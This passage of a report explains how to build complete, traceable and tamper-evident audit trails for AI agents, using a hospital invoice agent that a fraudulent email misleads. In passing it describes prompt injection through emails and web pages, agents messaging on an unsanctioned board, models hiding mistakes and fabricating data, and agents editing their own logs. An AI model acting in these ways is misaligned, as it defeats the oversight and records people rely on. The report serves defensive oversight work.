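Both sources offer the workable alternative of storing the content separately under stricter access controls. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. The span then holds a reference to the content, although OpenTelemetry's page lists a common method for such references as still to do. Sharif's draft would link the separate store to the audit record by record ID. With either approach, someone at the hospital has to set up the second store before the payment.

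In the payment example in Sharif's draft, an agent transfers £500 and leaves six records: the start of the session, a sanctions check, the reply to that check, the decision to approve, the payment call and the end of the session. An auditor could learn from them that the check came back clear, which version of the payment policy applied and that the payment succeeded. The amount appears as the estimated cost of the action. But no record names the recipient in readable form or includes the payment platform's reply.

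The draft's most useful addition is that it asks high-risk systems for two linked records of any action that moves money or changes outside data, one before the action with the authorization decision and one after it with the outcome. If the harness logged a payment only after it completed, a crash between payment and entry would leave no trace, and if it logged the payment only beforehand, an auditor couldn't tell whether it went through. When a first record has no matching second one, the hospital knows exactly which payment to check with the platform.

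Deployers can lose entries even with a good format. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to record by hand any calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. If a developer gives the invoice agent a new tool and forgets this step, the harness log will lack those calls. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of runs to save money. If the hospital keeps one run in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of discarding the trace of the fraudulent payment.

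Sampling makes sense for engineers diagnosing a slow service, since slow runs are usually numerous, but it may discard the one run an auditor needs. On Sharif's figures, storage costs are a weak reason to sample the basic record, because 10,000 records a day take up about 10 to 20 megabytes, or at most 7.2 gigabytes a year. The full text of emails and model inputs would take much more space.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

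The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be able to record, throughout their life, events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

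Article 12 specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, providers must work out which fields serve the three purposes.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* both put the minimum retention period at six months, unless another law sets a different period. Each duty covers only logs under the organization's control. If a vendor runs the harness in its own cloud and the hospital runs the supplier database, each may have to keep a different part of the trail,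 and neither article requires anyone to keep the complete trail.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the original start date of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

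- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates

The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, lists a later date, August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, under the Act's rules for systems already on the market.

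Many pages, including the IAPP guide for small companies, still give August 2026 as the deadline. Sharif's August draft does too, though it appeared three weeks after the change took effect. The draft also misstates Article 12. Its checklist presents the four items for biometric identification as general requirements, and it claims the article requires following recognized standards, but the text contains no such duty. A deployer should check the Act itself before relying on the draft's claims of compliance.

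Under the EU AI Act, an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers would probably not be high-risk, because paying invoices isn't among the listed uses. An agent that decides which emergency patients a doctor treats first would be. The hospital's main reasons for logging its invoice agent are that it needs to investigate losses and must follow accounting rules that apply whoever makes the payment.

### OpenAI's missing audit events

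OpenAI's API platform, which companies use to build software on its models, has an audit log of administrative changes, such as who created an access key or added a user. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. Engineers did not correctly set a configuration value that one of the new services needed to publish audit events. The service kept making changes for customers, but the audit events for those changes were lost.

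The gap lasted about three months. OpenAI did not detect it at first because an unrelated fault in the same publishing path had disrupted monitoring, and the company had no alert for a drop in the number of audit events. It opened an incident on February 19, 2026, after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix two hours and 17 minutes later.

Recovering the lost entries was much harder than fixing the fault. OpenAI asked Microsoft Azure, its cloud provider, for detailed histories of database changes, but none were available, and OpenAI's own change records were incomplete. It began rebuilding entries for 18 types of event from the data it still had. For six of these types, all updates, it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If a customer had raised a spending-related rate limit in December and lowered it in January, the restored log would contain only the January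 change.

The restored entries also lack the "actor" field, which held the user or service account behind each change, the access key or login session, and details such as the network address. OpenAI had stored these nowhere else. A company that found an unfamiliar access key from December could learn when the key was created but not who created it.

The database kept much of the result of each change but no record of the change itself. Similarly, if the log entry were missing, the hospital's supplier file would still contain the thief's account number on day 75, but it might not contain the old number or the name of the agent that replaced it. OpenAI is now adding actor details to the database objects themselves as a second source, and it advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs for the period.

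### Logs that never reached the reviewer

OpenAI's events were lost before publication. In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs at a later point, between the machines that collected them and central storage. Its cloud services use small conventional programs, also called agents, to collect log data and upload it. While fixing another logging problem, engineers introduced a bug that froze uploads from some machines. The programs kept collecting data in a local buffer and overwrote the oldest entries when it filled up.

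Microsoft took several days to detect the fault and told customers that logs from September 2 to 19 might be incomplete. The affected products included Entra, which records sign-ins, and Sentinel, which security teams use to search for attacks. Restarting a frozen program released the log data still in its buffer, but Microsoft couldn't recover data the program had overwritten.

The size of the buffer determines how long uploads can fail before entries are permanently lost. If the machine running the hospital's harness can hold two days of entries and staff take five days to notice a frozen upload, they lose the first three days of entries. A larger buffer is cheap, but it helps only if someone notices the failure before the buffer fills.

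JPMorgan's gap arose even later in the process, when some trading data never reached the software the bank uses to search for signs of market manipulation. In March 2024 two US banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, fined the bank about $348 million after finding that it had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. The Federal Reserve dated the deficiencies from 2014 to 2023.

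The bank found the gap itself and disclosed it to investors. It went back over the missing data and reported in early 2024 that it had so far found no employee misconduct. But it had lost years of timely monitoring, during which a manipulative trader on those venues might have gone unnoticed.

A third regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), fined the bank separately that May. It found that the bank had assumed a direct feed from an exchange could be trusted, and so had not properly tested whether one exchange's data was complete. A hospital could easily make the same assumption about its payment platform. If the platform's daily export covers only one of the hospital's two accounts, a reviewer could examine every line and miss all the payments from the other account.

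### Business on unrecorded channels

US brokerage firms must keep their business communications, so they archive company email and chat. For years, many employees also discussed business by personal text message and WhatsApp, which their employers did not record. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission over such messages. In September 2022, the two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against other large firms.

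In these cases the archives worked as designed, but the conversations took place outside them. The SEC encountered the problem when it sought records for other investigations, in which JPMorgan's brokerage arm had often failed to search employees' personal devices. The firm admitted that its failures had delayed investigators' access to evidence and sometimes denied it permanently. If an employee had deleted messages or replaced a phone, there might be no other copy.

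In PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers said that existing recordkeeping rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. By August 2026 neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specific to AI.

Agents may also find new unrecorded channels. An agent with a web browser can send a message through a form on a supplier's website, and the hospital's email archive will have no copy. Agents can also communicate with each other, as OpenAI's did on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. A deployer could reduce the problem by allowing connections only to listed destinations and logging blocked attempts. The list would have to be short enough that someone knows what each destination records.

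### Estimating what two logs both missed

In all these cases, people discovered the gap by some means other than reading the incomplete log. A more systematic way to find gaps is to compare two logs that record the same events separately. Suppose the hospital's harness log contains 9,600 payments for a period, the payment platform's log contains 9,500, and 9,200 appear in both. Then 400 appear only in the harness log and 300 only in the platform's, so the hospital knows of 9,900 payments in all.

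The hospital should first look at the unmatched entries. Some of the 400 may be requests that the platform rejected, which shouldn't be counted as payments. Some of the 300 may be payments someone made with the agent's key outside the harness. Others may be ordinary payments that failed to match because the two systems write the invoice number differently.

Suppose that all 9,900 turn out to be genuine payments. The hospital can then estimate how many are in neither log, with a method that biologists use to count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. Of the 9,500 payments in the platform log, 9,200 are also in the harness log. The harness log therefore caught about 96.8% of the payments on which the hospital can test it. If it caught the same percentage of all payments, its 9,600 entries are 96.8% of the total:

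total ≈ 9,600 × 9,500 / 9,200 ≈ 9,913

Subtracting the 9,900 known payments leaves about 13 that neither log recorded. Chance alone could put this estimate off by about seven in either direction. The calculation can't identify the missing payments, but 13 invoices at $48,200 each would come to more than $600,000.

The estimate depends on the two logs failing independently: a payment missing from one log must be no more likely than other payments to be missing from the second. A shared outage breaks this condition. Suppose both logs send their entries through the same network connection, which fails for an afternoon while the agent makes 100 payments. None of the 100 appears in either log, so the three counts don't change and the estimate is still 9,913. The true total would be about 10,013, so the hospital would be looking for 13 missing payments when about 113 were missing.

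If both logs tend to lose entries at the busiest times, a payment recorded in one is more likely to be in the other. The logs then match more closely than they would if their losses were unrelated, which makes each look more complete than it is and makes the estimated total number of payments too low.

The extreme case is comparing a log with a copy of itself. Sharif's draft recommends keeping records in two stores, one for everyday searches and one that only accepts additions, and comparing them hourly or daily. This detects entries that someone deleted or that one store lost. But if one recorder feeds both stores, an event it missed will be in neither. If each store has 9,600 entries and they all match, the formula gives a total of 9,600 payments with none missing, however many the recorder failed to log.

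The hospital can also check payments against its bank statement, which the bank compiles from its own systems. When an agent edits medical records or sends messages, there is no equivalent outside record, so the hospital relies more on its own checks.

### Sequence numbers and volume alerts

Sequence numbers can expose gaps in a log without the need for a second log. The harness numbers the events in each run consecutively before sending them to storage. If events 1 to 13 and event 15 arrive, the hospital knows that event 14 is missing and which run to examine. This works even when losses are rare.

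If the last three events of a run disappear, no later record reveals the gap. Sharif's draft therefore asks for a closing record that gives the number of records in the session. If the closing record is missing too, monitoring software should flag the session as "orphaned". When an agent resumes after a crash, it must add a record that documents the gap.

Sequence numbers also can't reveal an event that never received one. If the script that pays 30 invoices is recorded as a single event, the numbers have no gap where the individual payments are missing. The component that assigns the numbers matters for the same reason. If OpenAI's log store had numbered events on arrival, the surviving events would have had consecutive numbers and the log would have looked complete. If the faulty service had numbered events before trying to publish them, the lost events would have left a gap, provided a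 later event from that service got through.

An alert on falling volume is the simpler way to detect that a whole stream of events has stopped. OpenAI now monitors each type of event separately for unexpected drops. Separate monitoring matters because a rare type can disappear with little effect on the total. Suppose the hospital's agents generate 5,000 log entries a day, of which an average of two record changes to bank details. Losing both would reduce the total by 0.04%, far less than the normal daily variation.

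Even a separate alert would be slow for such a rare event. If the changes arrive at random, about one day in seven will have none, so staff would soon learn to ignore an alert sent after every empty day. Waiting for four empty days in a row would cause far fewer false alarms, since that would happen by chance in only about one in 3,000 four-day periods, but by then the hospital could have lost about eight entries. It could catch the loss sooner by counting each night how many suppliers' bank details differ from the previous night's copy of the file, and checking that the log has an entry for each.

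## Data lineage: what the agent read and what it changed

A log can contain every event in the hospital's case without showing how they are connected. The harness log might show that the agent opened an email at 09:10, changed a supplier's bank details at 09:14 and made a payment at 09:16, but not that the account number in the payment came from the email. An investigator needs data lineage to establish that, meaning the path of data from its source through each transformation to each use.

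### Lineage as a graph

Lineage is easiest to follow as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines three kinds of point:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or one version of a supplier record.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as a change to that record.
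- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The term covers people and organizations as well as software, so the accounts-payable manager and the AI agent are both agents in this sense.

A "used" arrow links an activity to an entity it drew on. A "wasGeneratedBy" arrow links an entity to the activity that produced it, and a "wasDerivedFrom" arrow links an entity to an earlier one that affected it. An "actedOnBehalfOf" arrow can record that the invoice agent acted for the manager.

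One thing can be several entities. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge count as two entities. In the same way, version 7 of the supplier record holds the old bank details and version 8 holds the thief's. The central part of the hospital's graph looks like this:

```
bank-details change   used             email
bank-details change   used             supplier record v7
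supplier record v8    wasGeneratedBy   bank-details change
supplier record v8    wasDerivedFrom   supplier record v7
supplier record v8    wasDerivedFrom   email
payment call          used             supplier record v8
payment call          used             invoice
payment instruction   wasGeneratedBy   payment call
payment instruction   wasDerivedFrom   supplier record v8
```

Derivation needs its own arrow because an activity can use something that doesn't affect the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, and notes that the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. If the agent had 12 other emails in its input when it changed the bank details, the change used all 13 emails, but the new account number came from only one. The standard leaves others to determine when a derivation exists.

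Timing can rule out some possible causes. An entity can't affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so an email the agent first opened at 09:20 did not cause the payment at 09:16.

### Tracing backward and forward

To find the cause, the investigator starts with the payment instruction and follows the arrows backward. The account number came from version 8 of the supplier record. The 09:14 change created that version, using the number from the email. Comparing versions 7 and 8 shows what the agent changed.

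To find the rest of the damage, the investigator looks for everything that used version 8. If the agent paid three more of the supplier's invoices before day 75, this search will find those payments. The hospital could also find them without lineage, by searching the payment platform for the thief's account number.

Lineage is more useful when the bad data has spread in other forms. Suppose the email also gave a new telephone number for the supplier, and the agent copied it into the record. Weeks later, a clerk calls that number to confirm a second change of bank details, and the thief answers. The next payment goes to a different account, so a search for the first account number misses it. A forward trace from the email leads to the telephone number, then to the call and the second change, if someone recorded the call.

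A forward trace can also flag too many activities. Suppose 60 activities used version 8, but 56 of them only looked up the supplier's postal address. Lineage that tracks whole records would flag all 60. Tracking individual fields would narrow this to the four that used the bank details.

### What is different about agents

In a conventional program, an engineer can often read the lineage from the code. For example, the code might copy the account field from the supplier record into the payment. A language model receives all its input together, and any part of it may influence any part of the output. If the input contains 40 documents and earlier results, the graph has 40 "used" arrows, and the log doesn't show which of those items influenced the output.

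*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, describes a similar problem. A log shows that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

Searching for copied text can narrow down which items influenced the agent. If the new account number appears in only one of the 40 items, that item is almost certainly its source. But text can influence an agent without reappearing in its output. For example, the fraudulent email might state that the supplier had already confirmed the change by telephone, and the agent might skip the hospital's own check as a result. The search would miss this influence because nothing in the payment call would match that sentence.

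An investigator can test for this kind of influence by removing an item from the input and running the agent again. Agents vary from run to run, so each test needs several runs. If the hospital ran the agent 20 times on the full input and 20 times with each of 40 items removed in turn, it would need 820 runs to examine one decision.

Even then, the test can miss a cause. Suppose the thief sent the email twice, and either copy would have been enough to persuade the agent. If the investigator removes one copy at a time, the agent still makes the change, and the investigator wrongly concludes that neither email mattered. To find the cause, the investigator would have to remove both together, which could mean testing all 780 pairs of the 40 items.

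Documents can also change after an agent reads them. If the log holds only the address of the hospital's payment policy, an auditor who opens it on day 75 may find version 5, even though the agent read version 4. Outside web pages are a bigger problem, because an attacker can plant instructions on a page and delete them once the agent has acted.

Many agents also save notes for later runs, so the cause of an action can lie in an earlier run. Suppose the agent reads the fraudulent email on Monday and saves a note with the supplier's new account number. On Thursday, another run retrieves the note and uses it to pay an invoice. Thursday's trace contains the note but not the email, so an investigator working back from the payment can get no further than the note unless it links to Monday's run.

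Wang and colleagues want each saved memory to include its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, its later revisions and how the agent produced it, for example by summarizing a document. With this information, a hospital that discovers a false note can find the notes and payments that followed from it. All the existing memory systems in the survey at least partly support writing and retrieving memories, but Wang and colleagues found none that fully handles conflicts between memories or checks a memory against its evidence. Some outside security tools do better during a run, but their results are lost when the session ends.

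### Influence is different from support

The survey's central distinction is between evidence that supports a decision and what influenced it during execution. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The fraudulent email led the agent to change the bank details, but it didn't justify the change, because the supplier hadn't sent it.

A document can also be relevant to an action without influencing it. If the agent had also opened the notice saying that the supplier never changes its bank details by email, the notice would contradict the change even if it had no effect on what the agent did. Influence explains how the loss happened, while support bears on whether the agent had good grounds for its action.

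Wang and colleagues define nine relations between items in a trace and group them by the kind of evidence that establishes them.

| Relations | Example in the invoice case | How an auditor can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | The change used the email and generated version 8 | Read the log; for updates, the system must also number its versions |
| Derive | The account number in version 8 is the one in the email | Compare the two texts |
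| Trigger, depend on | The agent would not have made the change without the email | Rerun the agent without the email, or track the flow of information during the run |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | The supplier's notice contradicts the email | Have a person or a model compare the contents |

More detailed logging therefore doesn't answer every question. Wang and colleagues advise a deployer with a limited budget to log individual steps rather than every word fragment the model produces, and to spend the money saved on the ability to rerun the agent and on a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Logging every word fragment would provide neither of these.

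The advice works only while the original model version is available. Without it, the hospital can still report what the agent read and did, but it can't rerun the agent to show that the email caused the change. The agent's own account of its sources is weaker evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

The survey identifies three gaps in current work:

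- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as checking claims, enforcing rules, auditing and recovering from errors.
- No benchmark in its catalog of 25 entries tests the complete chain of provenance.
- The systems it covers rarely report any protection of traces against later alteration.

These findings apply to the works the survey covers, which may not represent the whole field. Wang and colleagues started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions. No second coder independently checked their ratings, and 17 of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed.

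The second gap is hard to close because there is no agreed way to measure whether a trace is complete, and whatever is missing from a trace was never recorded in it. Wang and colleagues suggest building test runs in which a reference harness records everything, then scoring other systems against it. The scores would show how well a tracing system performs in the test, but not what it missed on the day of the hospital's payment.

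### What the hospital has to keep

The backward and forward traces both depend on material that the hospital must save during the run.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full input to each model call, in order | Listing everything that could have influenced the output |
| The version and hash of each document or record the agent read | Confirming which text the agent saw |
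| A snapshot of anything that may change or disappear | Reading that text later |
| Each changed record, before and after | Seeing what the agent altered, and tracing the effects |
| The versions of the model, system prompt, harness and tools, with their settings | Rerunning the agent, and finding other runs with the same fault |
| For each saved memory, the run that wrote it and its sources | Following a cause from one run to another |

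A hash is enough when someone else reliably keeps the document. If the supplier database stores every old version of its records, the hospital can retrieve version 7 and use the hash to confirm that the agent read that version. A lost document can't be recovered from its hash, so the hospital needs its own snapshot of the fraudulent email and of any outside web page.

Many runs read the same documents, so storing one shared copy of each reduces the space that snapshots take up. Suppose 2,000 runs a day each read a 200-kilobyte payment policy. Saving a copy with every trace would take 400 megabytes a day. The hospital could instead save the policy once and put a 32-byte hash in each trace, which would add 64 kilobytes a day.

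The graph should also record the versions of the model and its instructions. W3C's provenance model includes "plans", entities that describe the steps an agent intends to follow, and a plan can have its own provenance. If the hospital traces the loss to a faulty system prompt, it can find every run that used that version. The entry must identify the exact version of the model, because a label such as "latest" no longer identifies the version that ran once the provider releases a new one.

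### Recording the graph or rebuilding it

Developers can record lineage while the agent runs or try to reconstruct it afterward. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, extending the W3C model so that one graph contains an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls and the ordinary data processing around them.

A developer adds a short marker to each tool's code, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever the agent calls it. A wrapper around the model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. The software also links each tool call to the model calls that informed it.

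Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow that mimics one that the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing for 3D-printing metal parts. For each layer of a part, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of different control decisions, and another program scores the predictions. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then makes the decision. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error could spread through thousands of layers.

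From a decision, a user could trace the graph back through the scores and the previous decision to the sensor data, or forward to the later layers that the decision affected. A user could also retrieve the exact prompt and response behind a surprising choice. Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a few example queries and report no error rate. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still unfinished. Their software recorded only an ID and a name for the agent, although the data model can also store the versions of the agent's tools.

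Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, rebuild the graph from ordinary logs after the run. Their software works in three stages:

1. It looks for exact matches. If one call returned a file name and a later call contains the same name, the software draws an arrow between them.
2. It looks for weaker clues, such as shared search terms or table columns, and marks these links as candidates.
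3. A language model reviews the draft graph and proposes corrections. The software accepts only those that refer to real items and respect the order of events.

The finished graph keeps the three kinds of link distinct, so an auditor can give more weight to a link based on an exact match than to one suggested by a language model.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a physics calculation about a hypothetical hydrogen atom and on an analysis of cancer gene data. In the physics case, the graph showed how several quantities fed into one constant, which the agent reused in two later calculations. To measure accuracy, they marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces. They call the first results promising, but the full evaluation is still under way.

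The advantage of rebuilding is that the hospital can try it on day 75 without having prepared. The account number would probably give an exact match between the email and the change of bank details. But the method can't recover text that nobody logged. If the hospital had used OpenTelemetry's default settings, or logged only a hash of the arguments, it would have no account number to match.

### Data lineage in banking

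Large banks have been working on lineage for more than a decade. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many banks couldn't add up their risks quickly or accurately, because the figures were spread over incompatible systems. In January 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239, and gave banks three years to comply. Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three are for their supervisors, according to *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026).

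The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) assessed 31 of the world's most important banks, using data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with all the principles, and no principle was fully met by all 31. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage, which made it harder for them to detect faulty data.

The two-in-31 figure makes the banks look worse than they were, because a single minor shortfall rules out full compliance. Most banks received one of the top two ratings across the principles. But progress had nearly stopped. Kutler cites figures from the consulting firm PwC showing that the average rating rose by only 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022. The Basel Committee attributes some of the variation to closer supervision, which may have exposed weaknesses that earlier assessments missed.

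The committee has not published a new count since. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, describes lineage as still challenging. It attributes this to old systems, scattered data and constant changes in the lineage itself. Some banks also struggle to produce a new kind of report at short notice. The newsletter suggests practising in good times, and a hospital could practise by tracing an ordinary payment back to its source each month.

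Such repairs can take years, even under regulatory pressure. In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020) fined Citigroup's subsidiary Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. In July 2024, the OCC (2024) fined the bank a further $75 million because it had missed deadlines for fixing the problems. On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2024) fined Citigroup $60.6 million for making too little progress on data quality. The penalties total about $536 million, but they cover much more than lineage, so they don't show what poor lineage alone costs.

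The OCC had also amended its 2020 order in July 2024 to make the bank prioritize the repairs. It ended that amendment in December 2025, but the original order stayed in force, as American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* reports. Citi (2025) said at the time that most of its repair programs had reached or nearly reached their targets. In October 2026, the bank was still under its 2020 consent orders. It aimed to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027, hoping that regulators would then lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

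### The Defense Department's incomplete list

The US Department of Defense has a more basic problem. All eight of its department-wide financial audits, from the first, for fiscal year 2018, through fiscal year 2025, ended in a disclaimer of opinion, which means the auditors couldn't obtain enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. A disclaimer is not a finding that money is missing. Congress has given the department until the end of 2028 to obtain a clean opinion.

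The department has more than $4 trillion in assets, so auditors can't check every transaction. They take a sample and trace each item to source documents, such as a contract, an invoice and proof of delivery. The result applies only to the list they sampled from, so they first need a complete list of transactions that adds up to the totals in the accounts.

The department calls this list the "universe of transactions", and its inspector general has repeatedly reported the lack of a complete one as a serious weakness. Many separate systems feed the department's accounts, and some send only summary figures, so an auditor may not be able to trace a total to the purchases that make it up.

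The hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If an auditor sampled payments only from the harness log, each might trace to a genuine invoice, but the sample would include none of the 300 payments that only the payment platform had recorded. To find those, the auditor would have to start from the platform's log or the bank statement and look for a matching entry in the harness log.

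### How far the comparison with agents goes

The banks and the Defense Department had to add lineage to systems already in use, some decades old. A hospital about to introduce an agent can record lineage in the harness from the first day, which should be much easier. But the hospital may still depend on an old supplier database that overwrites bank details without keeping the previous version.

Accounting figures also follow fixed rules. If a bank has complete lineage for its total exposure to one borrower, anyone can add up the same loans and get the same total. But the hospital could have every document the agent read and still be unable to calculate that the agent would make the payment.

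Financial audits are also designed to find errors large enough to mislead someone who relies on the accounts. A payment of $48,200 is about one part in 83 million of $4 trillion. The Defense Department could get a clean opinion in 2028 even if many such payments were in the wrong accounts, but an investigation of an agent may concern a single payment.

The department can also replace some missing records by inspecting what it owns. The Marine Corps became the first military service to obtain a clean audit opinion after its fiscal year 2023 audit, which included physical counts of equipment and ammunition at its bases. The hospital has no similar way to replace a missing record of the text its agent read 75 days ago.

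## Integrity: whether the records can be altered

A record that survives until day 75 is useful only if nobody has changed it. Suppose the supplier database's log lists a clerk, not the agent, as having entered the thief's bank details. Someone with access to the log could have edited that entry afterward. Unless investigators can rule this out, they can't rely on the log to blame the clerk or clear the agent.

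### Who controls the record

The basic safeguard is separation of control, which means that someone other than the audited party must hold a record of its actions that the audited party can't change. The audited party may also keep its own log. Zhao counts the team that runs the agent as part of the audited party, so the outside record has to come from a system that another team runs, such as an email gateway or an authorization server.

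In the hospital, the rule applies first to the agent. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores its log, it may be able to edit the log. The hospital also can't rely on the agent's own summary of its work. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. The harness should send each log entry, as soon as it is written, to a machine the agent can't otherwise reach.

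Administrators need the same separation. Someone who manages both the agent and its log could switch off the check on new bank details, then delete the entry that shows the change. If a different person manages the log, the two would have to collude to hide the change.

The rule also covers vendors. If a vendor runs the harness in its own cloud, the trace may show that its email screening failed, which could make the vendor liable for the $48,200. The hospital should receive a copy of each entry during the run, because by day 75 the vendor would have had a motive and the time to change the trace.

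### Append-only storage

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. The harness's credential lets it add entries but not overwrite or delete them. To correct a mistake, the harness adds a second entry that refers to the first, and both remain visible.

Append-only mode doesn't protect the records from an administrator who can switch it off, edit an entry and switch it back on. The hospital could keep the records in a separate storage account that belongs to its compliance department and that nobody on the agent's team has a key to. Some cloud services also offer a lock that even the customer's own administrators can't lift before a set date. Brokerage firms use this lock to meet their storage rules.

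An outside auditor would still have to trust the compliance department and the cloud company. Hashes reduce the need for that trust because they can make changes to a record detectable, though they can't prevent them.

### Hash chains

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

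h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the payment is record 14 in the hospital's log. The logging software joins the hash of record 13 to the text of record 14 and computes the hash of the result. It then uses that hash to compute the hash for record 15. If someone later changes one digit of the account number in record 14, the record no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash makes record 15 fail the check instead, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also makes the check fail.

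But someone who controls both the records and the hashes can rebuild the chain. An administrator could change record 14, then recompute every hash from there to the end. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million records in seconds. The new chain would pass every check, because it is a correct chain for the altered records. The administrator could also delete the last 50 records, and the shorter chain would still be valid.

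Digital signatures don't reveal tampering by an administrator who holds the signing key, since the administrator can sign the altered records too. An unpublished hash chain protects the log only from people who can edit the records but not the hashes.

### Publishing the latest hash

The hospital can close this gap by regularly sending someone outside the latest hash and the number of records it covers. Suppose it sends both to its external auditor every midnight. If an administrator rewrites record 14 on day 10, the rebuilt chain won't match the hash the auditor received on the day of the payment. The auditor doesn't need to see any records until there is something to investigate.

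The more widely a hash is distributed, the harder it is to replace every copy. In 1995, the timestamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its records in *The New York Times*. To hide a later change to those records, someone would have had to alter newspapers in libraries and homes around the world.

Publication can't expose changes made before it. The agent made the payment at 09:16, so with publication at midnight an administrator would have 14 hours and 44 minutes to alter the record unnoticed. Publishing every hour would reduce this to 44 minutes.

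The auditor also can't tell from a mismatch what the original record contained. The auditor can find the first midnight at which the hashes differ, which narrows the change to one day's records. To recover the real account number, the hospital would need an unaltered copy of the log or the payment platform's own record.

### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain means handling many others. If the supplier's lawyer wanted to verify the payment record, the hospital would have to hand over every record from the payment to the next published hash, including confidential payments to other companies. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, whose hashes are h1 to h8, the tree looks like this:

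```
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)      h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)      h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8)

A = H(h12 ‖ h34)      B = H(h56 ‖ h78)

root = H(A ‖ B)
```

The hospital publishes only the root. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, it gives the lawyer an inclusion proof, which consists of h4, h12 and B:

1. The lawyer computes h3 from record 3.
2. Combining h3 with h4 gives h34.
3. Combining h12 with h34 gives A.
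4. Combining A with B gives the root, which the lawyer compares with the published one.

The lawyer has seen one record and three hashes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. At 5,000 records a day, that log would cover about seven months. At one to two kilobytes per record, it would take up one to two gigabytes.

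A consistency proof shows that records have been added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the auditor received A as the root when the log had four records, and now receives the root for all eight. The hospital supplies B, and the auditor combines it with the saved copy of A and checks that the result is the new root. If someone had altered record 3 in between, the result wouldn't match the new root. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of 1,048,576 records.

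A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and send the root of one to the auditor and the root of the other to the insurer. Each log would pass its own checks. The auditor and the insurer can detect this by comparing roots, or rely on an independent witness that receives every root and checks that each version of the log extends the previous one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to let outsiders make such checks.

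### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness recorded that the manager had confirmed the new bank details by telephone when she had not, the false entry would still have a valid hash and inclusion proof.

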